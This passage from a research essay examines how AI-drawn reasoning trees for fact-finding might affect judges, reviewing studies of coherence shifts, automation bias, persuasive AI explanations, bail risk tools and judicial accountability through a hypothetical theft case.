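Research on jurors suggests why stating reasons might do so little. The legal psychologist Dan Simon and his colleagues asked people how convincing they found different kinds of evidence, such as an eyewitness identification, outside any particular case. A person's rating of one item was largely unrelated to their ratings of the others. The researchers then put the same evidence into an ambiguous trial. As people began to favour a verdict, they came to see the evidence for it as stronger and the evidence against it as weaker. About half convicted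 and half acquitted, and nearly all were highly confident.

Simon calls this coherence-based reasoning, and the changes in the ratings are known as coherence shifts. As the evidence leads someone toward a conclusion, the emerging conclusion also influences how they see the evidence.

Carbone (2015), in *It Must Have Been Him*, tested whether two simple measures could prevent this. The 306 participants played jurors in a criminal case and rated the evidence several times as the case progressed. Some had to justify their decisions, and others had to play devil's advocate as they considered each item. Neither measure reduced the shifts. The participants were also unaware of how far their views of the evidence had moved.

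This is a problem for checking a tree link by link. Suppose a judge already leans towards convicting Ms Caro when she reaches the rule that a 19-year-old normally has many messages on her phone. The rule may look sounder to the judge because it supports the verdict she favours. She could examine each belief honestly and still approve the ones that favour conviction.

Carbone repeated the test with public defenders, the lawyers whom the state provides for people who cannot afford one, and found no such shifts. Lawyers may therefore be less prone to them, but applying any of these results to a different group is risky. Posner and Saran report that in the war crimes experiment, sympathy influenced the federal judges but not the students who did the same task, so more training does not always mean less bias.

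### Breaking a verdict into questions

Some courts make jurors reason in steps. In an American civil trial, a jury can return a special verdict, answering questions about the facts so that the judge can work out who wins. In Spain, jurors vote on a list of factual questions and give brief reasons for each answer. A reasoning tree similarly splits the ultimate fact into findings that a judge can accept or reject one at a time.

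*Diverging Decisions?* (2025) compared such procedures in a case similar to Ms Caro's. A maid sued her former employer for defamation because he had implied that she stole a piece of jewellery, which later turned up in his home. In the first of two experiments, 267 people read the case and decided it alone. Some gave an ordinary verdict, some answered the questions of a special verdict, and others wrote reasons for both sides either before or after an ordinary verdict. The maid was named either Latoya Jackson or Jennifer Becker, to suggest that she was Black or White.

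Neither the order of the reasons nor any other procedure changed the effect of her race on the verdict. That effect was not significant to begin with, and 44 percent of participants failed a question that checked whether they had noticed her race, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether stating reasons reduces racial bias.

The special verdict did make people much less likely to find for the maid than those in any other group. She could win only if they answered four questions in her favor, finding that he had defamed her, that this had harmed her, that he had acted with malice or recklessness, and that his statement was not true. Only 49 percent of this group found malice or recklessness, so at most that share could have found for her, compared with 66 percent of participants overall. People giving an ordinary verdict could find for her without deciding whether he had acted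 with malice or recklessness.

Requiring a separate finding on each element may be closer to the law, and it would help a defendant like Ms Caro if nobody had proved that she took the watch. But it changes how hard a case is to prove, which is different from reducing prejudice. The second experiment, in which 292 people deliberated in groups, had a similar result. Groups that used a special form with reasons favoured the plaintiff less than groups that gave an ordinary verdict.

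The effect of structure may also depend on who is on trial. The paper describes an experiment by the legal scholar Avani Sood about a mercy killing. The form of the verdict changed the outcome for a Christian defendant, whether Black or White, but not for a Muslim one. If a tree made judges stricter or more lenient with only some defendants, it could widen a gap it was supposed to close.

In earlier experiments by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, mock jurors decided more in line with the evidence when they heard it as a chronological story than issue by issue. A tree sorts the evidence by finding, so a judge may also need a timeline or a set of competing stories beside it.

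### Finding reasons for a biased decision

A judge who has made a biased decision can usually find reasons to justify it. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) ran experiments in which irrelevant factors influenced Chinese judges, then examined how the judges justified the results. Some interpreted a legal standard or concept to suit the outcome, and some argued that a law did or did not apply. Others found or denied that one event had caused another or that someone could have foreseen it. Still others drew different conclusions from the same facts.

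Judges use the last two techniques when finding facts, and could use both in a reasoning tree. A judge who dislikes Ms Caro can infer from four text messages that she deleted the rest, while one who likes her can infer that she used another app. Either judge could support the inference in the tree with a respectable rule of experience. Liu and Li conclude that their findings cast doubt on whether giving reasons guarantees transparency.

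This helps to explain why the judges in the war crimes experiment did not mention sympathy in their reasons. As Liu points out, they wrote those reasons after reaching a verdict and could not revise it. They therefore had no chance to change a decision they found they could not justify in writing. The experiment shows that reasons can conceal an influence, but it did not test whether writing them earlier would have reduced that influence.

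Reasons can leave out legitimate influences too. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) found that judges still used precedents without citing them in their reasons. A tree with a fixed list of permitted items could also encourage judges to write only what the rules allow.

### Expecting to answer for the decision

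The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that expecting to be questioned improves people's thinking only under certain conditions. Before forming an opinion, people need to know that they will have to explain themselves, but not which answer their audience prefers. They should also expect the audience to be well informed, to care about accuracy, to have a legitimate reason for asking, and to be interested in how they reach a decision rather than in what they decide.

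Under other conditions, the same expectation can make bias worse. People tend to move towards what the audience wants if they know what that is, and those who have already committed to a choice tend to spend their effort defending it. Timing therefore matters here too, even if nobody writes anything down.

Expecting to be questioned may explain some of the benefit that researchers credit to writing. Liu cites a 1998 experiment by Lerner, Tetlock and a colleague in which having to give reasons reduced the influence of irrelevant emotions. They attributed this to a stronger sense of accountability.

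Expecting readers may not be enough to reduce a judge's bias. Liu told some judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasoning anonymously. Of these judges, 16 of 25 (64%) awarded full compensation, compared with 18 of 29 (62%) who expected no readers. The sample was small, but the result is consistent with scrutiny affecting judges only when they have to face questions themselves.

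Data from real courts fit this picture loosely. In *Motivated Reasoning in the Field*, Lu and Chen (2024) studied US federal appeals court opinions from 1891 to 2013. When a panel was divided or midterm elections were near, judges dissented more often, but their writing and citations were less polarized. Judges shortlisted for a Supreme Court vacancy were more polarized in the precedents they chose. They may have known what the people making the choice wanted to see, but the data are observational, so other explanations are possible.

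A tree might create this kind of expectation, but only if the parties can read and contest it and the judge knows they can before she starts to form a view of the case.

### When the judge does not write the reasons

The judges who benefited from writing in these experiments all wrote their reasons themselves. Liu also tested delegating the writing, as American judges often do to their law clerks, and found that it reinforced the judges' bias.

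A judge who tells a clerk the result and asks for reasons never has to find out whether that result can be justified in writing. The clerk works out the reasoning, and the judge gets back a competent argument for her first reaction. A language model makes this easier because it quickly produces reasons for whatever result it is given. In HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), Liu says, "It's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want". He thinks this convenience might reduce self-reflection.

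A court in Shenzhen works in much this way. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, found that the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. They argue that this pattern is typical and will last however good the models become, because judges, not machines, are ultimately accountable for the decisions.

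In this pattern, the reasons come after the decision, and the judge does not write them. Those are the two features that these experiments give most reason to worry about. Liu and Li therefore predicted that the pattern could amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed. They tested this in an experiment with real judges and found mixed evidence.

Reinforcement is therefore a serious possibility but not an established effect of drafting with AI. Revising the draft might explain why the result was not clearer. A judge who reads a weak argument for her own decision may notice the weakness, particularly if she knows the file well. Or she may trust a machine's argument less than a clerk's. These are guesses, but they suggest that the effect could depend on how much a judge revises. A Shenzhen judge with several hundred cases a year has little time to revise.

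A judge who decides before seeing the model's draft is also less likely to adopt its mistakes, because the model cannot influence her initial decision. Reversing the order in Shenzhen so that the draft comes first could expose a weakness in the judge's thinking, but it could also lead her to rely too much on the model.

Some judges are trying AI for factual work. A US judge writing in Judicature described testing it for summarising evidence and drafting factual findings. Whether this helps or reinforces a bias may depend on how far the judge had made up her mind before she asked the AI, which the final document will not record.

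### A tree before, during or after the decision

The judge in Ms Caro's case might see a model's tree before she has formed a view. The timing would be right, but she would be reading reasons rather than writing them, and none of these experiments tested reading alone. If the benefit in Liu's experiments came from extra time to think, studying a tree might help about as much as a pause.

A tree with "she stole the watch" at the top might also do harm, because it suggests a verdict before the judge has considered any evidence, and she may interpret everything she reads afterwards to fit it. Two trees, one for guilt and one for innocence, would be closer to what Liu's judges wrote in the self-defence case. The judge should see both at the same time, because whichever she saw first could sway her.

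The evidence best supports a tree that the judge helps to write while she is deciding. The model could collect the evidence in the case and link each item to its place in the file. The judge would write the strongest reasons for each verdict, and the rules of experience behind them, before seeing the model's version. The model would save her less time than intended, but the effort of writing may make her notice a bad argument.

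She could also judge some rules before she knows which side they favour. For example, the program could ask her how many text messages she would expect on a 19-year-old's phone, and show her the police report only after she has answered. Her answer would be on record if her opinion of the rule later changed to suit a verdict. This approach borrows from Simon's method of asking about evidence outside the case, but it has not been tested with judges. It would work only if she had not already read the file.

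A tree that the model draws after the decision is the least likely to reduce bias, because the judge already has a result to defend and the model can supply the argument for it. At best, the tree might show her a gap that she is willing to take seriously. It could still help an appeal court or a party find a bad rule, but this is a different benefit from the reminder that Shen and colleagues describe.

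An experiment could compare these arrangements. Judges would decide Ms Caro's case from the same file, except that half of the files would mention an irrelevant fact that might make a judge dislike her. Some judges would decide unaided, some would write their own reasons for both verdicts, and others would receive the model's trees at different times. One group should wait for as long as the others spend reading or writing, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of a pause for the effect of a tree.

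Such an experiment would need more judges than the 97 in Liu's comparison between writing first and deciding immediately. If a tree reduced bias as much as writing appeared to, and sentences varied as much as they did in his experiment, a comparison between the tree and an unaided decision would need about 230 judges to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If the tree reduced bias by half as much, the same comparison would need about 930.

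## Whether explanations lead people to check the AI or defer to it

A judge who reads a model's reasoning tree may use it to look for mistakes, or she may find it convincing and stop looking. Most of the evidence on which of these happens comes from studies of bail scores, funding decisions and puzzles, so it applies to reasoning trees only indirectly.

### Overreliance and justified trust

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that language models' answers are not guaranteed to be correct, so users have to decide whether to trust each one. Users can err by accepting wrong output (overreliance) or rejecting correct output (underreliance). Many researchers, including Romeo and Conti (2025) in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, call overreliance automation bias. The table follows the definitions of Vasconcelos,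 Jörke and colleagues (2022) in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

| | The judge accepts the advice | The judge rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Justified trust | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Justified rejection |

How often a judge agrees with a program does not show how well she can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the program answers 100 yes-or-no questions about the facts and gets 80 right. One judge accepts the 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Another accepts 64 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Both agree with the program 80 percent of the time, but the first judge makes no mistakes and the second makes 32.

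Agreement with the AI also includes cases where the judge would have reached the same answer alone, so researchers need to know what she would have decided without it to measure its influence on her.

Prison officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials agree with the program 96.8 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures may reflect overreliance, but they don't establish it, because the 18 percent covers only the high-risk ratings, while the agreement rate covers all of them. If most ratings are low-risk and most of those are right, much of the agreement could be justified.

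### Judging defendants with a wrong machine

Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments with tasks similar to a court's. In the first, 150 people in Spain judged three short criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low and gave no reasons. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

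Half of the participants saw the rating and could confirm or change it before giving their own judgment. The others gave their own judgment first. In the third case, where the rating was wrong, 66 percent of the people who judged first got the answer right, compared with 37 percent of those who saw the rating first.

The advantage did not last once the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating and could confirm or change their judgment. Only 43 percent of them then gave the right answer, compared with 34 percent of the group that had seen the rating while judging, and this difference could be due to chance.

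Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the machine's wrong answer, while 58 gave the right one. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option, so the wrong rating mostly made people unsure. In a criminal trial, this uncertainty would do less harm when the evidence favours the defendant, because a judge who is unsure should acquit, but it could free a guilty defendant when the evidence shows guilt.

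The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements, and the machine was wrong in three cases. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the machine's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, and those who had seen the wrong rating put it at 28. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The benefit of judging first again disappeared when everyone could see the rating. Of the people who judged first, 31 percent got all three cases right, compared with 30 percent of the others.

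The participants were lay people reading short summaries, and Agudo and colleagues deliberately made the right answer obvious. They cite earlier research in which lay people and professionals responded similarly to such systems. A judge who has heard the witnesses might hold her view more firmly, but she also faces closer cases, where a wrong rating can more easily sway her.

The same paper describes an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people were more willing to follow an algorithm when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. People may therefore be more likely to accept a machine's advice when it fits their prejudices, and a judge could treat the links in a tree the same way.

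### Bail decisions in Wisconsin

The best evidence from a working court is a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by a team that includes the statistician Kosuke Imai. A judge there decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a promise to return or to require a cash deposit. A program called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

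*Does AI help humans make better decisions* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge went against the AI's recommendation in just over 30 percent of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. It did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions.

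Researchers can't count all wrong decisions directly, because nobody can observe what someone would have done under a decision the judge did not make. Random assignment lets them estimate how the program changes the number of wrong decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 people, of whom 750 would commit no new crime if released without a deposit. If the judge releases 600 of these 750 without a deposit when not using the program, and 580 when using it, the program has led to 20 more unnecessary deposits. The researchers don't need to know who those 20 people are, or even that the total is 750, as long as the total is the same in both groups.

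The judge was not reliably correct either when departing from the recommendation. But the program alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring more unnecessary deposits. Llama 3, a language model that the researchers gave the same information, would also have done worse. If the judge in this court had deferred more, decisions would probably have been harsher but no more accurate.

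Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole. They conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most, that judges often override them, and that there is no sign of overreliance so far. In one study of sentencing in Virginia, the recommendations lost influence over time, although one might expect judges to grow more dependent on them.

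Frequent overrides show that judges do not always follow the AI, but they do not rule out overreliance. A judge who rejects 30 percent of recommendations at random would still accept about 70 percent of the wrong ones. Overrides can also introduce prejudice. In Virginia, judges who departed from the recommendations tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say may reflect the judges' own bias.

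Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges in which a minority outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to detain people who lived in another state, although living out of state does little to predict misconduct.

The review mainly covers American tools that produce a score from a few recorded facts. A judge knows things about the defendant that such a tool does not, which gives her an obvious reason to disagree with it. A language model that has read the whole file and writes several pages of argument gives her fewer obvious reasons to disagree, so she might defer to it more.

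### Explanations that persuade

Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, used a strategy game and a simulated radiology task to test whether explanations help people catch an AI's bad advice. Explanations did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it, but they saved time and often made people's decisions more accurate.

These results are compatible, because an explanation can make people accept more advice, both right and wrong. Suppose a machine is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, someone accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, and so decides 70 cases correctly. With explanations, the same person accepts 75 right answers and 14 wrong ones, and decides 81 correctly. The person is more accurate overall but accepts four more wrong answers, and the better average does not help the people in the 14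 cases where a wrong answer is accepted.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that tested explanations written by a language model. In it, 228 people screened 48 real entries to a competition for global health projects. Some worked alone, some saw whether GPT-4 recommended passing or failing an entry, and some also saw GPT-4's written reasons. The data include 3,002 decisions.

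People with AI advice were 19 percent more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. The advice improved screening whether or not it came with reasons. Adding reasons made people follow the advice more often without improving their screening further, and it may have led them to reject more unusual entries with high potential. The reasons had the most influence when they were persuasive and consistent across criteria.

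An earlier report on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), separates factual criteria from matters of opinion. On factual criteria, written reasons did not significantly change how often people followed the AI's recommendation. On matters of opinion, people followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. The 72 experts among them responded much as the others did.

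This pattern is worrying for rules of experience, because many are closer to opinion than to facts a judge can look up. For example, she can't check in the file whether a 19-year-old who deletes messages is probably hiding something, the way she can check whether the police report mentions four text messages. She may therefore accept the claim just because it is fluently written.

iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quotes a later version of the paper, according to which written reasons work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Mouse tracking gives a slightly different picture. People who clicked more on a recommendation to fail an entry on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they also saw reasons. Perhaps looking closely made them sceptical, or perhaps they already disagreed and were looking for support.

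### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

An AI system can also change how much evidence people require without changing how often they are right. Suppose two judges each try 100 guilty and 100 innocent defendants. The first convicts 70 of the guilty and 10 of the innocent. The second convicts 80 of the guilty and 20 of the innocent. Each makes 40 mistakes, but the second convicts ten more innocent people because she accepts weaker evidence.

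Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates this threshold from the ability to tell the two groups apart. If H is the share of guilty defendants whom a judge convicts and F is the share of innocent ones, her threshold is

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)],

where Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A lower c means that she needs less evidence. It is about 0.38 for the first judge and 0 for the second.

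*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used this measure in an experiment with 290 people. Each puzzle showed 16 words, and participants decided whether a given theme was present. The AI was right 70 percent of the time. The AI's design varied between groups, but the groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

| What participants saw | Change in threshold compared with no AI |
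|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence and tools but no recommendation | −0.09 (could be due to chance) |

A recommendation from the AI lowered the threshold, and lowered it most when it came with an explanation. That drop was nearly as large as the difference between the two judges above. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at solving them, but their thresholds did not fall any less.

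Word puzzles are very different from a criminal trial, where the law sets a high threshold for conviction and judges know the harm of convicting an innocent person. The participants were lay people, so the result about knowledge does not show how trained judges would react. Still, the experiment identifies a risk that a court would miss if it measured only accuracy. It matters a great deal to Ms Caro whether a tree makes the judge more accurate or just more willing to convict.

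### An explanation that led people to overrule the AI

Explanations can also prompt people to reject advice, as Chan (2026) found in *Preference for Explainable AI*. Participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans from an American lender, using an AI's predictions of who would default. Some explanations revealed that the AI had penalized borrowers for being women or for not being white. People who saw this were more likely to override the recommendation.

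These people rejected advice from the AI because of the reason behind it. They did not catch a mistake in the ordinary sense, since the AI's recommendations would have made the most profit. Shen and colleagues similarly want judges to refuse to rely on a defendant's origin, even if it helps to predict guilt.

But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as willful ignorance, since knowing about the penalty would have made it harder to profit from it. The avoidance faded when the explanations seemed purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. A court that rewards a judge for closing cases gives her a similar reason not to open the tree.

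The explanations also had to reveal the penalty, and a language model's written reasons often leave out what influenced it.

### The cost of checking

Differences in the effort of checking may be why explanations help in some experiments but not in others. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose, not always consciously, between checking the AI's answer and accepting it, and that they check when the benefit seems worth the effort. Many earlier studies used explanations that took about as much effort to check as the task itself, such as a written argument about a passage that people could read themselves.

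In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not reduce overreliance on the AI. On harder mazes, they did, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when people earned more for a correct answer.

One can write the choice as a rough inequality. A check is worthwhile if

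p × d × L > c,

where p is the probability that the advice is wrong, d is the probability that a check would reveal the error, L is the number of minutes it would be worth spending to avoid the error, and c is the number of minutes the check takes. (This c is not the threshold in the previous formula.) Suppose p is 0.05, d is 0.8 and L is 60. The check is then worth up to 2.4 minutes. If the explanation hides errors so well that d is only 0.1, the check is worth just 18 seconds.

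An explanation therefore has to make checking less work than redoing the task, and it has to expose the error. A route drawn through a maze does both, since anyone can see where it crosses a wall. So did Chan's explanations, which stated the penalty outright. GPT-4's opinions about competition entries did neither, because a reader would have had to assess each entry independently to know whether the opinion was sound. The studies differ in many other ways, so this account of the results is plausible but not established.

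Getting people to check AI becomes harder as the AI improves. In the inequality, lowering p from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the time worth spending on a check from 2.4 minutes to about 29 seconds. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that reached a similar conclusion about organisations, where motivating people to oversee AI gets harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

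Rejecting advice can take more work than accepting it. When an official in Catalonia changes a RisCanvi rating, a second person has to approve the change, while confirming the rating takes one click. A court would create the same imbalance if it made judges explain why they rejected a link but not why they accepted one.

### A tree with 40 pieces of evidence

Whether a tree as large as those in Shen and colleagues' test set makes checking cheaper depends on the kind of error.

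| Error in the tree | What the judge has to do to find it | Effort compared with having no tree |
|---|---|---|
| It misquotes a document | Open the passage and compare | Much less |
| A rule of experience is doubtful | Ask whether the rule is true, how strong it is and whether it fits the case | Less, if the rule really supports the step |
| Evidence does not support a finding | Read the evidence and draw her own inference | About the same for each link |
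| Important evidence is missing | Read the whole file | The same |
| Something outside the tree influenced the model | Nothing in the tree would reveal it | The same or more |

A tree is therefore most useful for catching misquotations and badly chosen rules, as long as each item links to its source. It does little to reveal omissions and may make them harder to notice, because a diagram with 40 items looks complete.

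A tree of this size will usually contain a mistake even if its links are reliable. If each of 40 links has a 95 percent chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. But on average only one link in 20 will be wrong, so after approving a long run of good ones, the judge may skim the rest. If the links were as unreliable as those of the agent that Shen and colleagues tested, she might instead reject good links along with the bad.

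The judge could save effort by starting with the links that matter most. If the parties agree that Ms Caro entered the room, the judge can leave that branch until last. The inference from four text messages to concealment deserves more time, because the defence disputes it and the rest of its branch depends on it.

### Seeing the AI afterwards

A court could require the judge to record her own view before the system shows her anything. Both of Agudo and colleagues' experiments showed that this protects the first view, but it did not protect the final decision once people saw the wrong advice. Another experiment by Green and Chen was more favourable. People estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and the most accurate were those who made their own estimate first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's. Seeing advice second may help when the advice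 is mostly right, but it may not prevent mistakes when the advice is wrong.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first, use the AI as a second opinion, and leave any disagreement to an auditor or a committee. A court would not have the resources to convene a committee for every case, but it could keep the judge's first view and require her to name the evidence that changed her mind if she departs from it. This would at least record the AI's influence. However, a judge who has committed to an answer may defend it, as the research on reason-writing suggests, and then the second opinion would have no effect even when it is right.

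### Showing the case for both outcomes

A system could instead present the best argument for guilt beside the best argument for innocence. Benk and Miller's results suggest that it should not also recommend a verdict. The threshold still dropped when participants had tools for exploring alternatives but also saw a recommendation. Participants who had the evidence and the tools but no recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI. They spent 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

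In Ms Caro's case, this means showing two trees equally prominently, with no score or highlighted verdict. The second tree makes some errors much easier to find. The judge no longer has to think of the other messaging app herself, because the tree for innocence includes it.

However, a model can write a fluent argument for almost anything, so two trees could make a clear case look close. Many of Agudo and colleagues' participants moved to "medium" after one wrong rating, even though all the testimony pointed the other way. The trees should therefore show how much evidence each side has for each step, and mark any step that has none.

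### Requiring an answer at each contested step

The third remedy makes the judge answer a question before she can go on. At the step about the phone, the program might ask whether the evidence proves that Ms Caro deleted messages, and show the model's answer only after she has given hers. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, earlier research found that these functions reduce overreliance but also make people reject more good advice. People also tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a court should not choose between designs by asking judges which they prefer.

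A judge who had to answer forty questions would probably click through them without checking each step. The program should ask only about steps that the parties dispute or that would change the outcome, perhaps five or six in a case. The parties can help choose these steps, since a model that missed a weak step when drawing the tree may miss it again when picking the questions.

This remedy fits a reasoning tree best, because it uses the intermediate findings and makes the judge commit to one small answer at a time instead of a whole verdict. It also works well with a two-sided display, which shows her the strongest argument on each side after she answers. She would still be exposed to wrong advice then, and nobody has shown that answering step by step protects her better than a single early verdict did.

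A court could test the combination on old files by planting errors in some of the trees, such as a misquoted report, a link that proves nothing or a missing witness. It would then count how many of these errors judges accept and how many sound links they reject. The second count is needed because a display that made judges suspicious of everything would score well on the first.

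## What accountability requires beyond a visible record

Even a judge who checks a tree carefully will miss some errors. If a missed error leads her to convict Ms Caro, Ms Caro needs not only a copy of the diagram but also someone who has to answer for the mistake and someone else with the power to correct it.

### The parts of accountability

In a 2007 paper, the political scientist Mark Bovens called the two sides of accountability the actor, who has to explain himself, and the forum, which can question him. For a court that uses AI, the relationship between them raises five questions:

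- **Who answers?** The judge who signed the judgment does, but perhaps also the court administration that chose the system and the company that built it.
- **To whom?** It could be the parties, an appeal court, the judge's superiors or the public.
- **For what?** A judge can answer for convicting Ms Caro. She can't answer for how the company trained the model.
- **With what record?** The forum needs to know what the judge had in front of her and what she did with it.
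- **With what consequence?** Most legal systems protect judges from lawsuits over honest mistakes, because fear of punishment could influence their decisions. The usual consequence is that an appeal court overturns the decision or orders a new trial.

People often confuse accountability with transparency, explanation or the right to contest a decision. A court that streams its trials is transparent, but viewers cannot make the judge explain herself. A judge who writes full reasons has explained her decision, but this does little for a defendant with no right of appeal. People convicted by an English jury can contest the verdict, even though the jury gives no reasons for it.

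### One tree, two settings

The same tree contributes very different amounts to accountability depending on who can see it.

| Part | Only the judge sees the tree | The parties and the appeal court see it too |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The judge, for her judgment | The judge, for her judgment and the steps she adopted from the tree |
| To whom | Nobody, for the tree itself | The parties and the appeal court |
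| For what | The reasons in the judgment | Also each link and rule of experience she adopted |
| Record | A diagram that she can change or delete | A fixed copy in the court file |
| Consequence | None for a bad step that stays out of the judgment | The appeal court can overturn a finding that depends on a bad step |

Suppose the tree contains the rule that a theft suspect who erases her messages does so to conceal guilt, but the judgment mentions only "the evidence from the phone". If only the judge has seen the tree, Ms Caro's lawyer cannot challenge the rule.

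Disclosure solves this only if the tree counts as part of the judge's reasons. Otherwise, the appeal court can reply that the reasons are in the judgment and the tree is just a program's output. A simple solution is for the judge to mark each important step as accepted, rejected or replaced, and to state in the judgment that the accepted steps are part of her reasons.

Appeals still cannot address some errors. Suppose a system writes the same bad rule of experience in one of every 1,000 cases. The rule would then appear in over 700 of the more than 700,000 cases counted in the Shenzhen courts' white paper up to the end of August 2026. But a judge who closes 744 cases a year would see it less than once a year on average, and would have no reason to suspect a pattern. Only someone with records from many judges could find the pattern. The court administration therefore has to answer for the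 system separately, for example to an outside auditor who can have the system withdrawn.

### A tidy record can look like scrutiny

Some researchers argue that making a system visible can give people a false sense that someone is accountable for it. In 2018 the communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford described ten limits on using transparency to hold algorithms to account. Information changes little if the people who receive it have no power to act on it. A very large disclosure can hide the one item that matters. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find, understand and act on problems, and they can see the parts of a system without understanding how it works.

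All of this could happen with a reasoning tree. A defendant without a lawyer might receive a diagram with 40 rules of experience a few weeks before the deadline for an appeal. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans do not get enough help with 92 percent of their civil legal problems. The right to inspect a tree would be of little use to many of these people.

The record can also replace the checking it is supposed to prove. Williams found that New York's rules and guidelines on AI in the courts prescribe training, checklists and human review in place of the missing evidence on errors. The courts' technology division approves AI tools for staff, but only as technologically safe to use, not as suitable for any particular legal task. A tree with 40 ticks beside its links could mislead people in the same way, because a judge can tick a link without checking it.

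In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) makes a similar point about European law. She argues that its guarantees of explainability and human oversight may have little practical effect unless people can meaningfully examine AI output.

### The judge takes the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's examples, which include the crash of Air France flight 447, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

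A judge who approves a faulty tree deserves some of the blame, because she could have rejected it. But she didn't choose the system, write its instructions or set her own caseload. If an inquiry into Ms Caro's conviction examines only the judge's approval, the next judge will use the same system with just as little time. Williams finds a similar shift of responsibility in New York, where the rules leave the evaluation of AI tools to the people least able to do it. At least one judge there has improvised reliability tests while deciding a dispute.

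Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the bail experiments described earlier, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In a 2022 paper, he concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, since a human is supposedly there to catch the errors.

*Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) describes how American sentencing courts treat COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Its maker refused to disclose the algorithm, calling it a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS because studies had validated its overall accuracy, although Justice Shirley Abrahamson criticised its opacity. According to Lim and Akdemir, evidence that COMPAS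 disadvantages African Americans has not stopped courts from using it, because judges keep their discretion over the sentence. Courts thus treated this discretion as a reason not to examine the program.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively. The public should then be able to review this evidence. For a reasoning tree, a court would have to run experiments with planted errors and publish the results before any judge used the system on a real defendant. The judge would still be responsible, but the court administration would also be accountable for this evidence.

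### A written step can be appealed

The best reply to these critics is that a party can appeal against a step in the reasoning only if it is written down. Even if most people ignore the tree, it may still help a defendant whose lawyer reads it.

A recent American case supports this. Gultekin-Várkonyi describes how, in July 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey withdrew an opinion that contained fabricated quotations and misdescribed earlier rulings. A lawyer in the case had been able to spot the errors because they were in the published text. That October, Neals told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission.

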